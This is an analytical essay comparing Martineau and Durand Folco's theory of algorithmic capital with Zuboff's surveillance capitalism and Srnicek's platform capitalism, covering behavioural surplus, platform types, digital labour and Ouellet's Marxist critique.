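# Martineau and Durand Folco on algorithmic capital, against Zuboff's surveillance capitalism and Srnicek's platform capitalism

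## The two earlier theories and the book that answers them

Surveillance capitalism, platform capitalism and algorithmic capitalism are three names for the economy that has grown up around companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, popularised "surveillance capitalism" as a term for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour. Nick Srnicek, a theorist of the digital economy, uses "platform capitalism" for an economy in which firms that own digital intermediaries extract and control data. Jonathan Martineau and Jonathan Durand Folco, scholars working in Canada, hold that each name covers only part of a larger change, which they date from the financial crisis of 2007–08. They use "algorithmic capital" for a logic of accumulation, a social relation and a form of power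 based on algorithms, and "algorithmic capitalism" for a society in which algorithmic capital predominates.

Choosing a name for the system partly means choosing what to oppose. If the problem is surveillance, a legislature could in principle ban it and leave the rest of the market alone, and Zuboff writes in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* that it "may even be outlawed". If the problem is that a few firms own the platforms, the remedy concerns ownership, and Srnicek (2017) ends *Platform Capitalism* by suggesting that "we must collectivise the platforms". Martineau and Durand Folco want to replace capitalism with a democratic and "technosober" society that deliberately limits its use of digital technology. The diagnosis determines which remedies seem inadequate, but it doesn't dictate the politics, since one could accept all of Srnicek's economics and ask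 only for antitrust law.

Many other names are in use. Valluy (2022), in *Sur L'âge du capitalisme de surveillance (2019) de Shoshana Zuboff*, reproduces a list that also includes informational, cognitive, rentier and racial capitalism. A single label on the list often covers several ideas. For instance, John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney's "surveillance capitalism" has little to do with Zuboff's.

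Martineau teaches at the Liberal Arts College of Concordia University in Montreal and has written a book on time and alienation under capitalism. Durand Folco teaches social innovation at Université Saint-Paul in Ottawa and works in political philosophy. Durand Folco (2022) used the term "algorithmic capital" in a magazine article, *Bienvenue au royaume du capital algorithmique*. In *The AI Fix?*, Martineau and Durand Folco recall becoming convinced that the changes they were studying, from labour to international relations, called for new concepts. The Montreal publisher Écosociété published the resulting book, *Le capital algorithmique*, in 2023. Each of its twenty chapters argues for one thesis.

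In an English summary of *Le capital algorithmique*, Durand Folco and Martineau say they want to bring a Marxian framework into the study of AI and to update Marxist political economy to account for algorithms. They credit Zuboff and Srnicek among the many writers they build on, but complain that most of the literature keeps to a single sector or issue. Maxime Ouellet, a media scholar at the Université du Québec à Montréal and the book's chief critic, quotes the book's stated aim of offering a new "grande théorie" and calls the task extremely ambitious. He has a point about the scale, since the theses range from housework and policing to the climate and the international order.

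The English edition, *Algorithmic Capital*, comes from Verso Books. The bookseller Schweitzer Online listed it in advance as a 496-page paperback due around 22 September 2026, with no translator credited.

### Zuboff's surveillance capitalism

Zuboff's story begins at Google around 2001. The company had always collected data on how people searched, as a by-product of their queries. It treated these logs as waste at first, but its engineers then learned to use them to improve the search engine. Zuboff calls this loop the behavioral value reinvestment cycle. All the value in the data went back to users as better results, so Google had nothing left to turn into capital.

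The dot-com bust changed this, because investors now wanted revenue. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their advertisements appeared beside. Google now began using its logs to match advertisements to searches. It turned out to hold far more data than the search engine needed, and the excess was worth a great deal. Zuboff calls user data beyond what a firm needs to run or improve its service "behavioural surplus".

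Google feeds behavioural surplus into machine-learning systems and sells the resulting forecasts, which Zuboff calls prediction products. Because it sells forecasts and not the data itself, she explains in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of her 2019 book, its executives can keep saying that they do not sell personal information. Zuboff (2020) names the click-through rate, the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it, as the first such product to succeed worldwide. The buyers are businesses betting on what people will do next, in what she calls behavioural futures markets. In her account, users are the source of the raw material, not the customers or, despite the popular saying, the product.

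As evidence, Zuboff cites Google's revenue, which rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from behavioural surplus. Google was also running a new kind of auction for its advertising space, and Zuboff herself reports that Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, said the company learned from the auctions what business it was in. She reasonably regards the auctions as part of the same system, but the growth is also consistent with the view that Google had simply built a better advertising agency.

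The rest of the theory follows from competition. When several firms sell predictions, the one with the most accurate predictions wins, and accuracy depends on data. So firms first build systems to track as much activity as they can. When volume is no longer enough, they look for variety. They extend their tracking from the browser to homes, cars and streets, and to people's voices, gait and mood. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is one of Zuboff's main examples. By 2018 Amazon had deals with home builders to put its speakers into the ceilings of new houses. Google's Nest thermostat is another example. Two London scholars worked out that a buyer who joined Nest's whole ecosystem of connected devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

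Firms eventually discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to cause it. Zuboff calls the methods for this economies of action, and considers them the only really new element, since industrial firms had long pursued scale and variety. Her cases include the game *Pokémon Go*, which steered players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits, and devices that shut down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late. In an experiment at Facebook, researchers altered users' emotions without their knowledge by changing what they saw on the site.

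Zuboff calls the ability to do this across a whole population instrumentarian power, which steers behaviour through data and digital devices rather than force. Critics of Google often compare this power to totalitarianism, but Zuboff contrasts the two. Totalitarian states used violence and sought control of people's souls, while the companies that hold instrumentarian power don't care what people believe as long as their behaviour is profitable.

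Her evidence is thinnest here. Much of it comes from people in the industry describing what they can do or would like to do, and some of their claims are modest. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that the technology can make people do things "even if it's just five percent of people". Influencing five per cent of customers can be very profitable, but it falls far short of the guaranteed outcomes that she thinks the industry is heading towards. Her examples also don't measure the combined effect of many such nudges on one person's life.

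Zuboff also offers an explanation for why the public has not stopped any of this. Older industrial firms needed people as workers and customers, which gave those people some leverage. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its market value peaked at about $225 billion. Google was worth $532 billion at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000. Its paying customers are other businesses. Users depend on the services for work, school and friendship, so they keep using them even though they object. In a 2015 survey, 91 per cent of respondents disagreed that a discount made up for collecting their information without their knowledge. Zuboff thinks users will have to find their own forms of collective action, as industrial workers once did.

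In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) insists on separating the economic logic from the technology. Surveillance capitalism, she argues, depends on algorithms and platforms but is not the same as either, and she finds it easy to imagine a digital world without it. In the definition that opens the book, she calls it a "rogue mutation of capitalism", which implies that it mutated from a healthier form.

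### A few terms from Marx

Zuboff is not a Marxist, but she borrows from Marx when she writes that surveillance capitalism repeats the "original sin" of primitive accumulation, his term for the seizures of land and other resources that gave capitalism its start. Srnicek, Martineau and Durand Folco use Marx's vocabulary more systematically, and much of the later disagreement depends on a few of these terms.

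Surplus value is the value that workers produce beyond what they are paid, which the employer keeps. If a worker's day adds $300 to the value of a firm's goods and the day's wage is $200, the surplus value is $100. Exploitation, in Marx's sense, is the taking of that $100, so even a well-paid engineer with a kind boss can be exploited. Behavioural surplus is different because it is a stock of data, and a firm can hold it without having employed the people it describes.

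Dispossession means taking something from people without employing them. Landlords dispossessed villagers by fencing off the common land where they had grazed animals, and Zuboff compares Google to those landlords when she speaks of "digital dispossession." Rent is income from owning and controlling access to something rather than from producing it. According to Srnicek, Amazon collects rent on its servers as a landlord does on a flat.

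A regime of accumulation is a relatively stable pattern by which capital grows over a historical period. The usual example is that of rich countries after the Second World War, when factories mass-produced goods and unions secured wages high enough for workers to buy them.

### Srnicek's platform capitalism

Srnicek treats technology companies simply as capitalist firms, which must make profits to fend off competitors, and sets aside their culture and political ambitions. He starts with the breakdown of that postwar pattern, decades before Google. By the mid-1960s Japanese and German manufacturers were undercutting American ones. The world's factories could now make more than they could profitably sell, prices fell, and manufacturing profits went into a long slump. Firms responded by cutting inventories and staff, attacking the unions and moving work abroad, but their competitors did the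 same and the overcapacity remained.

Investors therefore looked for returns elsewhere. In the late 1990s they put more than $256 billion into over 50,000 new internet companies. Most of the enthusiasm ended with the crash, but the cables and servers remained. Central banks had also become used to responding to economic trouble by making borrowing cheaper, and they went much further after the crisis of 2008. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25 per cent in August 2007 to almost nothing by December 2008. With safe assets paying so little, investors turned to risky ones, including technology companies that had never made a profit. Unemployment had meanwhile doubled in the United States, so many people were willing to take whatever work such companies offered.

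That explains where the money came from. To explain what firms did with it, Srnicek turns to data, which he regards as a raw material like oil. He uses "data" to mean records that something happened, as distinct from knowledge of why. Such records had always had some use, but the older kind of firm was poorly suited to gathering them because it made a product, sold it, and learned almost nothing about what the buyer did next. Sensors and storage then became cheap, and firms needed a form of business that could take advantage of this.

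The form they arrived at was the platform, which Srnicek defines as a digital infrastructure that enables two or more groups to interact, such as drivers and passengers on Uber or advertisers and people searching on Google. Because the platform sits between its users and hosts their dealings, its owner can record everything that happens there. The owner also sets the rules. Uber decides when prices surge, and its app has shown passengers phantom cabs that made supply look greater than it was, though the company presents itself as a neutral meeting place for supply and demand.

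Platforms also tend towards monopoly because of network effects. The more people use a platform, the more valuable it becomes to everyone else on it. People join Facebook because their friends are already there. More searches improve Google's results, and better results attract more searches. A rival with plenty of capital would still lack the users and the data. Owners speed up the move towards monopoly by giving one service away and making the money back on another, as Google does with free email and paid advertising. In 2016 Google and Facebook together took 76 per cent of online advertising revenue in the United States.

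The giants still compete, but largely over data and the positions from which to collect them. Srnicek expects this competition to draw firms that began in search, retail or social networking into one another's markets, and to make them lock users into closed systems. He distinguishes five types of platform, from advertising platforms to "lean" ones like Uber that own few physical assets, and he expects those that collect rent to prevail. In early 2016, Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, was already earning more profit than its core retail service.

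The two halves of this history don't fit every firm equally well. Google launched its advertising system in October 2000, so the cheap money that followed 2008 can't have produced it. The financial explanation best fits lean platforms, which Srnicek calls a post-2008 phenomenon and expected mostly to fail. In a post on an LSE blog, he links the two halves by saying that idle capital let the large companies build and expand the infrastructure for extracting data. This account is plausible for how those companies grew but less so for how they began.

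Srnicek's account of Google's early years is nearly the same as Zuboff's, and he cites her earlier articles for it. He also agrees with her that asking such companies to respect privacy misses the point, because their business is to override it. But she thinks capitalism has gone wrong, while he thinks it is carrying on as usual with a new raw material. He doubts that platforms will end the long slump in manufacturing, and thinks they may worsen it by taking revenue from the firms that depend on them.

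Srnicek writes that it "makes a difference" whether new technologies begin a new regime of accumulation or continue an old one, because this affects where the next crisis might come from and what will happen to labour. In his view, the apparent novelties hide long-running trends, but some of the changes are important. Martineau and Durand Folco, in a 2023 article on labour, start from the premise that the regime is new.

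## What they take from Zuboff and what they reject

Martineau and Durand Folco take their general picture of capitalism from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who describes it as an economy together with the households, nature and public power it depends on. Fraser leaves out technology, so in *The AI Fix?* they turn to Zuboff and to Kate Crawford, who studies the minerals, energy and human labour behind AI.

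Martineau and Durand Folco credit Zuboff with two contributions, one of them economic. They call *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* a breakthrough because it identifies the "founding mutation" of capital in this century, in which firms now accumulate capital by extracting data and using algorithms to turn it into something valuable. Zuboff dates the change to 2001 and they date it to 2007–08, but the dates are compatible if firms invented this method in 2001 and it began to dominate in 2007–08. That seems to be what they mean, since they write that the big technology companies overtook extractive, industrial and financial firms after 2008 and then carried their methods into those sectors.

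Zuboff's other contribution is the idea of instrumentarian power. Martineau and Durand Folco value it because it treats the ability to steer people's conduct as a form of power in its own right, which an account of profits alone would miss. They say it moves the analysis from a narrowly economic view towards a sociology of domination. This is probably why their definition of algorithmic capital includes a form of power.

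Zuboff gives little evidence of how well the steering of behaviour works, and Martineau and Durand Folco add little more. One of their examples is Amazon's plan to use customers' past purchases to ship them goods they had not ordered. They concede that Amazon had hopes for this plan only "for a while at least".

Martineau and Durand Folco use Zuboff's vocabulary throughout their own analysis of the home. Samsung's Family Hub refrigerator has cameras, a voice assistant and an app for supermarket deals. The Sleep Number 360 bed records heart rate, breathing, movement and the sounds in the room. Martineau and Durand Folco write that such devices yield a "behavioral surplus" that firms trade on "predictive product markets" or reinvest.

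Martineau and Durand Folco extend Zuboff's account in their treatment of the reinvestment. They point out that casual talk at home is ideal material for training speech recognition and language models. Zuboff treats machine learning mainly as a way to produce forecasts for sale, but they also count the trained system as part of what firms accumulate. This difference matters much more for a company that sells access to a language model than for one that sells advertising.

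Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) also mention "several important affinities" with Zuboff in a footnote to *Les quatre moments du travail à l’ère du capital algorithmique*. In the same footnote, they distance themselves from writers who think capitalism is giving way to a new feudalism.

### Capitalists without workers

Martineau and Durand Folco call the absence of labour the "single most important flaw" in Zuboff's theory. She describes capitalists "but strangely enough, no workers". In their terms, she has replaced exploitation with dispossession. This choice affects who counts as a victim. If Google's only wrong is to take data, the victims are its users, and a law against taking it would solve the problem. If its profits also depend on underpaid work, workers are victims too, and the same law would solve only part of the problem.

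Zuboff does discuss labour. In a passage of her 2019 book, reprinted in a course handout from Université Paris 1, she recalls Marx's image of capital as a vampire feeding on labour, then writes, "Instead of labor, surveillance capitalism feeds on every aspect of every human's experience." Her article comparing Google's payroll with General Motors' appeared in *New Labor Forum*, a journal about labour. There she contrasts the twentieth century's struggle between industrial capital and labour with a new one between surveillance capital and whole societies. In her account, companies like Google need few employees, and those they compete to hire are mostly top data scientists.

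Zuboff replaces labour deliberately, but her reason rests on counting employees, which leaves out workers who aren't on the payroll. Facebook had never employed more than 18,000 people by the end of 2016, but Martineau and Durand Folco point out that it also relies on many contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, to moderate what users post. Appen, an Australian company, supplies eight of the world's ten largest technology companies with people who do small tasks online, some of which train algorithms.

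Zuboff could answer that her subject is what is new in capitalism, and that she never claimed wage labour had ended. She writes that surveillance capitalism keeps the older "laws" of capitalism, such as competition and profit maximisation, and adds new ones. This answer is reasonable for Google's advertising business, the case from which she developed the theory, but less so for Amazon.

In Zuboff's account, Alexa gives Amazon data about how people live, which the company uses to predict their demand for services such as plumbing, house cleaning or restaurant delivery. Martineau and Durand Folco accept this account but add the workers who fulfil the orders. When someone tells Alexa to order dish soap, employees and contractors, many of them in precarious jobs, have to pack and deliver it, and the ease of the spoken command helps to hide them. Martineau and Durand Folco also give the hypothetical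 example of a household using Alexa to assign tasks to a hired cleaner, which makes the assistant a kind of supervisor. Warehouse and delivery workers already do this kind of hidden work for Amazon, and a theory of the company that leaves them out misses a large part of its business.

### Class, race and the planet

Martineau and Durand Folco also complain that Zuboff says little about injustices of class, gender and race, although algorithms make them worse. They have good grounds, since her 2019 article sets surveillance capital against "the entirety of our societies" and declares "We are the native peoples now", comparing all users to colonised peoples, whatever their social position.

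Zuboff does see that a broad category can hide differences. She cites the writer Harriet Martineau, who in 1833 criticised aristocrats for lumping manufacturers, artisans, labourers and paupers together as the lower classes. Zuboff adds that workers took decades to emerge as a group with their own interests. But she concludes that users should now emerge in the same way, as one group. A warehouse picker whose employer tracks her every movement and a consultant whose thermostat tracks his are both users, and Zuboff's argument gives no obvious way to tell their interests apart.

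Zuboff's later work contains some material of this kind. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) lists categories that the online advertising industry uses to sort people, among them "Women's Health", "Pregnancy" and "Ethnic Specific". She warns that such data could help someone stalk women seeking abortions in American states that have criminalised the procedure. But she uses this harm to women to illustrate the dangers of data extraction in general.

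Martineau and Durand Folco try to go further by asking how a device affects relations between men and women. Amazon gave Alexa a female-sounding voice, and they cite research suggesting that users bond more easily with an assistant that fits the stereotype of a secretary or housekeeper. Many users, including children, also shout at it. Martineau and Durand Folco worry that this teaches people to treat domestic work as something done by inferiors. But they also mention that users may take out on Alexa some of the bad temper they would otherwise direct at another person, and they don't have the evidence to choose between the two possibilities.

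Their ecological criticism of Zuboff is fair, at least for the 2019 article. She mentions nature there mainly to make a comparison, arguing that an information civilisation will thrive at the expense of human nature as industrial civilisation did at the expense of nature. She reports that 24 companies were running 320 giant data centres in 2017, and that Microsoft invested $20 billion that year. She discusses how few people these companies need, but not how much electricity or water the data centres use.

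The criticism of Zuboff on geopolitics is too strong. In the 2022 article, she argues that China has been developing digital systems for authoritarian rule since at least 2010 and has exported them to dozens of countries, while the democracies failed to offer an alternative. She also gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 a large role. In 2000 a majority of the US Federal Trade Commission had proposed basic federal privacy protections. After the attacks, Congress lost interest, and the intelligence agencies came to depend on private companies for data that the Constitution made it hard for them to collect themselves. Zuboff cites a study of 13 countries, including France, Germany and Canada, whose governments all practised mass data collection. She refers readers to her 2019 book for the alliance between the agencies and the companies, so that argument was not new in 2022.

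Martineau and Durand Folco also use "geopolitics" to mean the inequality between rich countries and the poorer ones that supply minerals and cheap labour. For this they rely more on Crawford than on Zuboff.

### How far beyond privacy?

Zuboff calls for rights to a future and to "sanctuary". Martineau and Durand Folco's last objection is that such demands "do not stray very far from a liberal-minded protection of privacy". Some of her writing fits this description. In the 2019 article she quotes a US Supreme Court justice who defined privacy as the individual's choice about what to disclose, and she accuses the companies of taking that choice away.

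But Zuboff has long been scathing about asking companies for privacy. In her 2019 book, as quoted on a web page from the film school in Łódź, vnLab's *surveillance capitalism* (2020), she compares it to asking Henry Ford to make each Model T by hand. She doesn't expect much from individual choices either. In an opinion piece, she calls the belief that "privacy is private" a delusion. Her example is a face-scanning system that Delta Air Lines tried at Atlanta airport. Of nearly 25,000 customers a week, 98 per cent agreed to use it, saving an average of two seconds each at boarding. Each passenger made what looked like a private choice, but facial recognition affects everyone, including people who never agreed to it. According to an interview with her, The Irish Times' *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie* (2023), she thinks people cannot realistically opt out on their own, and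 she wants the European Union's recent laws on digital services and markets to lead to something stronger.

In the 2022 article, Zuboff wants democracies to abolish the secret, large-scale extraction of data about people. She compares this with the abolition of slavery and child labour, practices that societies eventually decided not to compromise on. She thinks regulation cannot work because it leaves the source of the harm in place. Content moderation and fact-checking come too late, after the systems that profit from false or violent material have already spread it. Ending the extraction would remove the financial reason for building such systems. She also says that the focus on privacy has obscured the larger issue of who gets to know things about whom and who decides.

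This demand is much more drastic than *The AI Fix?* suggests. Such a ban would end the advertising business of Google and Facebook in its present form. The article came out a year before *The AI Fix?*, which bases its criticism on the 2019 book.

Martineau and Durand Folco are still right that Zuboff remains a liberal. She relies on legislatures, new rights and public institutions, and a ban on secret extraction would leave private ownership and wage labour as they are. She also still values privacy, and in a later commentary attacking the Trump administration's AI plans she writes of "the sanctuary that only privacy makes possible". Someone who thinks capitalism itself is the problem will find her approach insufficient, but that disagreement has little to do with privacy.

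### Ouellet's charge of dependence

Maxime Ouellet thinks that Martineau and Durand Folco have criticised Zuboff for the wrong thing. In *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* (2024), his review of *Le capital algorithmique* in the journal *Philosophiques*, he praises the book's survey of the literature, which runs to 870 notes. But he places the book with Zuboff's among the big books of recent decades whose authors are too fascinated by whatever looks new.

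He exaggerates when he argues that the thesis of a new logic of accumulation rests "essentiellement" on Zuboff. Martineau and Durand Folco take their account of the 2008 crisis and the money that followed it from Srnicek and others, and their emphasis on labour from Marxists. But they do rely heavily on Zuboff for the central step, how data about people's behaviour becomes a source of profit. They call her discoveries "monumentales" and credit them with making it possible to grasp the radical novelty of algorithmic capital.

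Ouellet also finds the same liberal individualism in both books. He means that the authors mostly condemn the loss of personal autonomy, when the more serious danger is that societies lose the ability to set their own rules and goals together. Zuboff's earlier work gives this reading some support. In *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas describes the theory she developed with James Maxmin, in which the desires of individual consumers come first and a clever entrepreneur then satisfies them. Zuboff sounds similarly individualist in her 2019 article, where she sums up the user's position as "Once I was mine. Now I am theirs."

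The charge fits her 2022 article much less well. There she attacks Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, for promising to "empower" individuals against institutions, and replies that only a democratic society can secure anyone's rights. The charge also doesn't quite fit Martineau and Durand Folco, who themselves object that Zuboff replaces exploitation with the manipulation of individual lives. Ouellet acknowledges that they discuss exploitation and alienation, but he complains that they usually understand these as things that happen to individuals or to groups of victims.

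Ouellet's most important objection is that Zuboff detaches her "new" form of accumulation from the longer history of capitalism, a mistake he says Martineau and Durand Folco repeat. His own history begins in the early twentieth century, when large corporations replaced the factory owner. Following the Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, he argues that such corporations control their markets and can produce more than they can easily sell, so they have to create demand through advertising and products designed to wear out. After the Second World War, marketers developed ways of watching consumers and capturing their attention. Ouellet considers these the origin of the profiling tools that Google and Facebook use, and he sees Google as improving on fifty years of earlier work. Governments absorbed more of the surplus through military spending, which paid for early research on AI and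 for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

Zuboff partly answers this criticism. She grants that advertisers have always tried to shape behaviour, but says that monitoring and influencing people continuously and automatically is new. In 2022 she also discussed the intelligence agencies and the free-market ideas of Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, which she thinks persuaded American politicians to leave the internet companies alone. But she mostly treats the state as a lax regulator and an eager customer. In Ouellet's account, the state helped pay for the technology long before Google existed. Zuboff's explanation of surveillance capitalism is weaker because she says so little about this.

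The long history of data collection doesn't rule out a new stage of capitalism, though. Marketers could have collected data for decades before any large part of the economy came to depend on it. To show that nothing fundamental changed, Ouellet would need evidence that the older kind of consumer research mattered to profits in a comparable way, and he gives no figures for this.

Martineau and Durand Folco published both articles in 2023, before Ouellet's study, so neither is a reply to it. But they knew of his view, since *The AI Fix?* cites his 2016 book on "cybernetic capitalism" in its account of how Silicon Valley offered technology as the cure for neoliberalism's failures. They also acknowledge much continuity. They write that the new regime "builds on" neoliberal capitalism before going beyond it, and they accept that the market was already taking over housework before smart speakers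 existed. They say the extraction of data is what is new in the home. This part of their theory owes the most to Zuboff, and Ouellet's history challenges it most directly. Adding workers to her account doesn't answer his objection, which is about when that account begins.

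## What they take from Srnicek and where they part from him

Martineau and Durand Folco criticize Srnicek much less than Zuboff. In their two 2023 articles, they cite him for facts and classifications and correct him in a sentence or two, but offer no extended critique. In a passage of *Le capital algorithmique* that Ouellet quotes, they list "platform capitalism" among thirteen rival labels and complain that so many names may cause confusion, but this complaint isn't specific to Srnicek. Most of their differences with him therefore show only in how they use his work. The sharpest difference, which they never put to him directly, is over whether people who use social networks are working.

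### The money after 2008

In *The AI Fix?*, Martineau and Durand Folco describe investment moving from financial products to technology after the crisis. They cite Srnicek for this, along with *Inhuman Power*, a 2019 book by Nick Dyer-Witheford and two co-authors.

Besides keeping interest rates low, central banks created money to buy bonds and other assets, more than $12.3 trillion worth by early 2016 according to Srnicek. The purchases pushed down the return on bonds, which added to the pressure to take risks. American companies meanwhile held $1.9 trillion in cash and similar holdings. Technology companies had a disproportionate share, partly because they could shift profits to tax havens by moving intellectual property, whereas a carmaker would have had to move factories. The lost taxes gave governments another reason to cut spending, which left central banks to revive the economy with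 more cheap money.

Martineau and Durand Folco adopt this history but go further, arguing that technology became a "new engine of economic growth" and that an algorithmic logic gradually replaced the financial one. Srnicek sees an important shift in how firms operate, but he regards the boom in companies like Uber as "an outlet for surplus capital". He points out that start-up funding in 2015, at $59 billion, was well below the nearly $100 billion of 2000. On this evidence, his caution seems right. The flow of money shows where investors hoped to find profits and helps explain why the change might date from 2007–08, but it doesn't show that a new way of making profits had taken over.

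### Srnicek's types of platform

*Les quatre moments du travail* also adopts four of Srnicek's five types of platform. The main advertising platforms are Google, which got 89 per cent of its revenue from advertisers in early 2016, and Facebook, which got 96.6 per cent. Cloud platforms, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out computing. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, compares this to electricity, which factories once generated for themselves and later bought from a central supplier.

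Industrial platforms, such as Siemens's MindSphere and General Electric's Predix, connect the machines in a factory to one another and to suppliers and customers. At a test factory run by the chemical company BASF, the assembly line can give every soap bottle its own fragrance, colour and label as orders come in. Lean platforms, such as Uber and Airbnb, leave the cars, the flats and most of the work to other people and take a cut of each transaction. In the United States they save around 30 per cent on labour costs by classing their workers as independent contractors.

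They leave out one type, the product platform, which owns something and rents it out as a service. Zipcar is one because, unlike Uber, it owns its cars. Rolls-Royce is another because it charges airlines for each hour they use a jet engine. It keeps the maintenance work, which by some estimates has profit margins seven times higher than the engines do. It uses sensors on the engines to detect when a part is wearing out, which makes it hard for outside repair firms to compete.

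Martineau and Durand Folco don't explain the omission. Perhaps Rolls-Royce fits badly with their idea of a platform, because it mostly deals with its own customers rather than bringing strangers together. But Srnicek's own definition, which requires at least two groups of users, has the same difficulty. Martineau and Durand Folco also disagree with Srnicek about lean platforms. They treat these as the archetype of a platform, whereas he considers them a step back to the dot-com years, when companies chased growth and hoped for profits later.

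### A market and a firm at once

Srnicek calls the platform a new business model. Martineau and Durand Folco think it is better seen as a hybrid of a market and a firm, an idea they take from the sociologist Antonio Casilli. A firm hires people and directs their work, while in a market independent buyers and sellers deal with one another. A platform coordinates people it mostly doesn't employ, collects data about them, and captures part of the value their dealings produce.

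Their example is YouTube, which coordinates three groups and sets a different price for each. Advertisers pay, viewers watch for free, and popular creators sometimes receive money. Meanwhile, YouTube collects data, mainly to get better at matching the groups with one another but also to make money from the data. It captures value by selling advertisers the attention of viewers attracted by other people's videos. Other platforms capture value by charging commission or by leaving users to do unpaid tasks.

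Casilli (2022), in *Plateformes numériques*, gives the example of Glovo, a delivery service that charges restaurants 30 per cent of each sale and customers a few euros for delivery. It pays couriers to be on the platform, which he calls a negative price. A platform can also change these prices. YouTube is known for suddenly cutting off creators' income when it revises its rules. In its early days it attracted professional video makers from other services but made them accept unpaid amateur status. Creators in this position depend on YouTube much as employees depend on an employer, although YouTube does not employ them.

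This description is useful, but it corrects Srnicek less than it seems to. He already defines the platform, in IPPR's *The challenges of platform capitalism*, as a business model "premised upon bringing different groups together". Martineau and Durand Folco credit him with the point about different prices, and he and Casilli both draw on the same 2003 article by the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole. Casilli rightly objects that Srnicek's list of types doesn't tell us what makes something a platform, but Srnicek's separate definition does.

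Casilli adds an emphasis on capture. For YouTube to capture value from people outside the company, those people must produce it, and Srnicek doubts that most of them do.

### Why "algorithmic" and not "platform"?

In an interview with Berthier (2024), in *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, Durand Folco says he prefers his own term because companies now use personal data to train AI as well as to make money directly.

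Srnicek's framework already covers the use of data to train algorithms. The first use of data he lists in his 2017 book is that they "educate and give competitive advantage to algorithms". He says Google invests heavily in AI to analyse data better than its rivals. He also describes AI as a product in its own right, with Google renting out pattern recognition and audio transcription, and Microsoft selling businesses the tools to build their own bots. Casilli likewise says that data both earn money and run the algorithms, and he keeps the word "platform". So the reason Durand Folco gives isn't enough to justify a new name.

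A stronger reason to prefer "algorithmic" to "platform" would be that it better describes a company that doesn't need a platform. Suppose a company trains a language model largely on text from the public web and sells access by subscription. Srnicek could class it as a cloud platform, since it rents out computing. But it doesn't have to bring two groups together or record their dealings to get its raw material, and his explanation relies mainly on those features.

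Durand Folco describes a model centred on personal data. Srnicek's concept is wider in this respect, because he also counts records of jet engines, crops and the weather as raw material.

### Are users working?

Digital labour is paid or unpaid work done on or for platforms. It is often split into small tasks and produces data. Much of it is obviously work, such as driving for Uber or labelling images for a few cents each. Martineau and Durand Folco acknowledge that ordinary use of social networks is more controversial, but they think it is "useful" to call this labour, whether or not people enjoy it, because it produces economic value.

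Following Casilli, they distinguish several ways in which users' activity creates value for platforms. Someone who reviews a restaurant or adds a hashtag helps the platform sort its content. The resulting data can bring in money from advertisers or investors. The activity can also train algorithms, as when a company uses the photographs of faces that people upload to develop facial recognition. This shows that users are valuable to platforms, but it doesn't yet show that they are working, since an oilfield is valuable to an oil company without doing any work.

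Srnicek sees users' activities much like an oilfield, as the natural source of a raw material, which in this case is data. In his account, the work comes afterwards, when data scientists and their software turn the records into something advertisers will pay for. He objects that people who speak of "free labour" tend to treat all social life as work for capital, and asks why companies would then need to build platforms to capture it. He also points out that Google uses a great deal of data that no one produces by socialising, from credit records to the pictures its mapping cars take.

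Srnicek's main argument concerns competition. In Marx's theory, the value of a product depends on the time it normally takes to make. A workshop that spends ten hours on a chair can't charge double if its rivals need only five, so the owner has to speed up the work or close. Srnicek sees no such standard for messages between friends. Facebook wants people to spend more time on the site, but it has no competitor whose users write messages more efficiently.

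This is convincing for birthday greetings but less convincing for YouTube's creators. Those who live on a share of advertising revenue compete with other creators and have good reason to make videos faster and more cheaply. The category that Martineau and Durand Folco borrow from Casilli includes these professionals, ordinary users, contract moderators and the "click farm" workers who mass-produce likes. The same answer is unlikely to be right for all of them.

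Srnicek also makes a weaker argument. If billions of users were working for free, he says, capitalism should be booming, but the world economy is stagnating. By his own figures, however, the technology sector accounted for only about 6.8 per cent of the value added by private companies in the United States, so it could have been exploiting its users and still have been too small to end a long slump.

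Ouellet makes a stricter case from Marx's theory of value. He accuses Martineau and Durand Folco of confusing the creation of value with its appropriation. He argues that only wage labour generates surplus value and that the platforms take theirs from other industries. Suppose a shoe company gets $100 of surplus value from its workers and spends $20 of it on Facebook advertisements. On Ouellet's view, Facebook's $20 comes from the shoe workers, and the users who scroll past the advertisements add nothing to the total. Facebook can charge the $20 because it controls access to users' profiles.

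He supports this by arguing that data, algorithms and other products of knowledge have no exchange value because reproducing them takes almost no time. For him, neither writing a Facebook post nor publishing erotic material on OnlyFans produces value. But this argument applies equally to the code that Google's salaried engineers write, so it can't show what is different about unpaid users.

Martineau and Durand Folco could reply to both critics with a claim from *The AI Fix?*, that collecting data from work, leisure and housework alike disrupts the "essential equation between labor time and production of exchange value". If so, the test Srnicek and Ouellet apply no longer works. But then we need another way to measure value, which a list of the ways users are valuable doesn't provide. Without one, we can't say how much of Facebook's profit comes from its users and how much from its engineers,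 its moderators or the workers of the companies that advertise there.

### What depends on the answer

If users are working, platforms have found an enormous supply of unpaid labour, and they will try to make it more productive, as employers do with their staff. Users could also reasonably ask for wages, and some already have. Martineau and Durand Folco mention the class actions that people who ran AOL's online communities brought against the company about twenty years ago, and later demands from contributors to the *Huffington Post* and the video service Vine.

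If users aren't working, advertising platforms are, in Srnicek's word, "parasitical" on the industries that do produce value. The platforms' profits would be a cost to other capitalists, not a sign that capitalism had recovered. It would make little sense to demand a wage for posting, and more sense to argue about who owns the platforms and controls the data.

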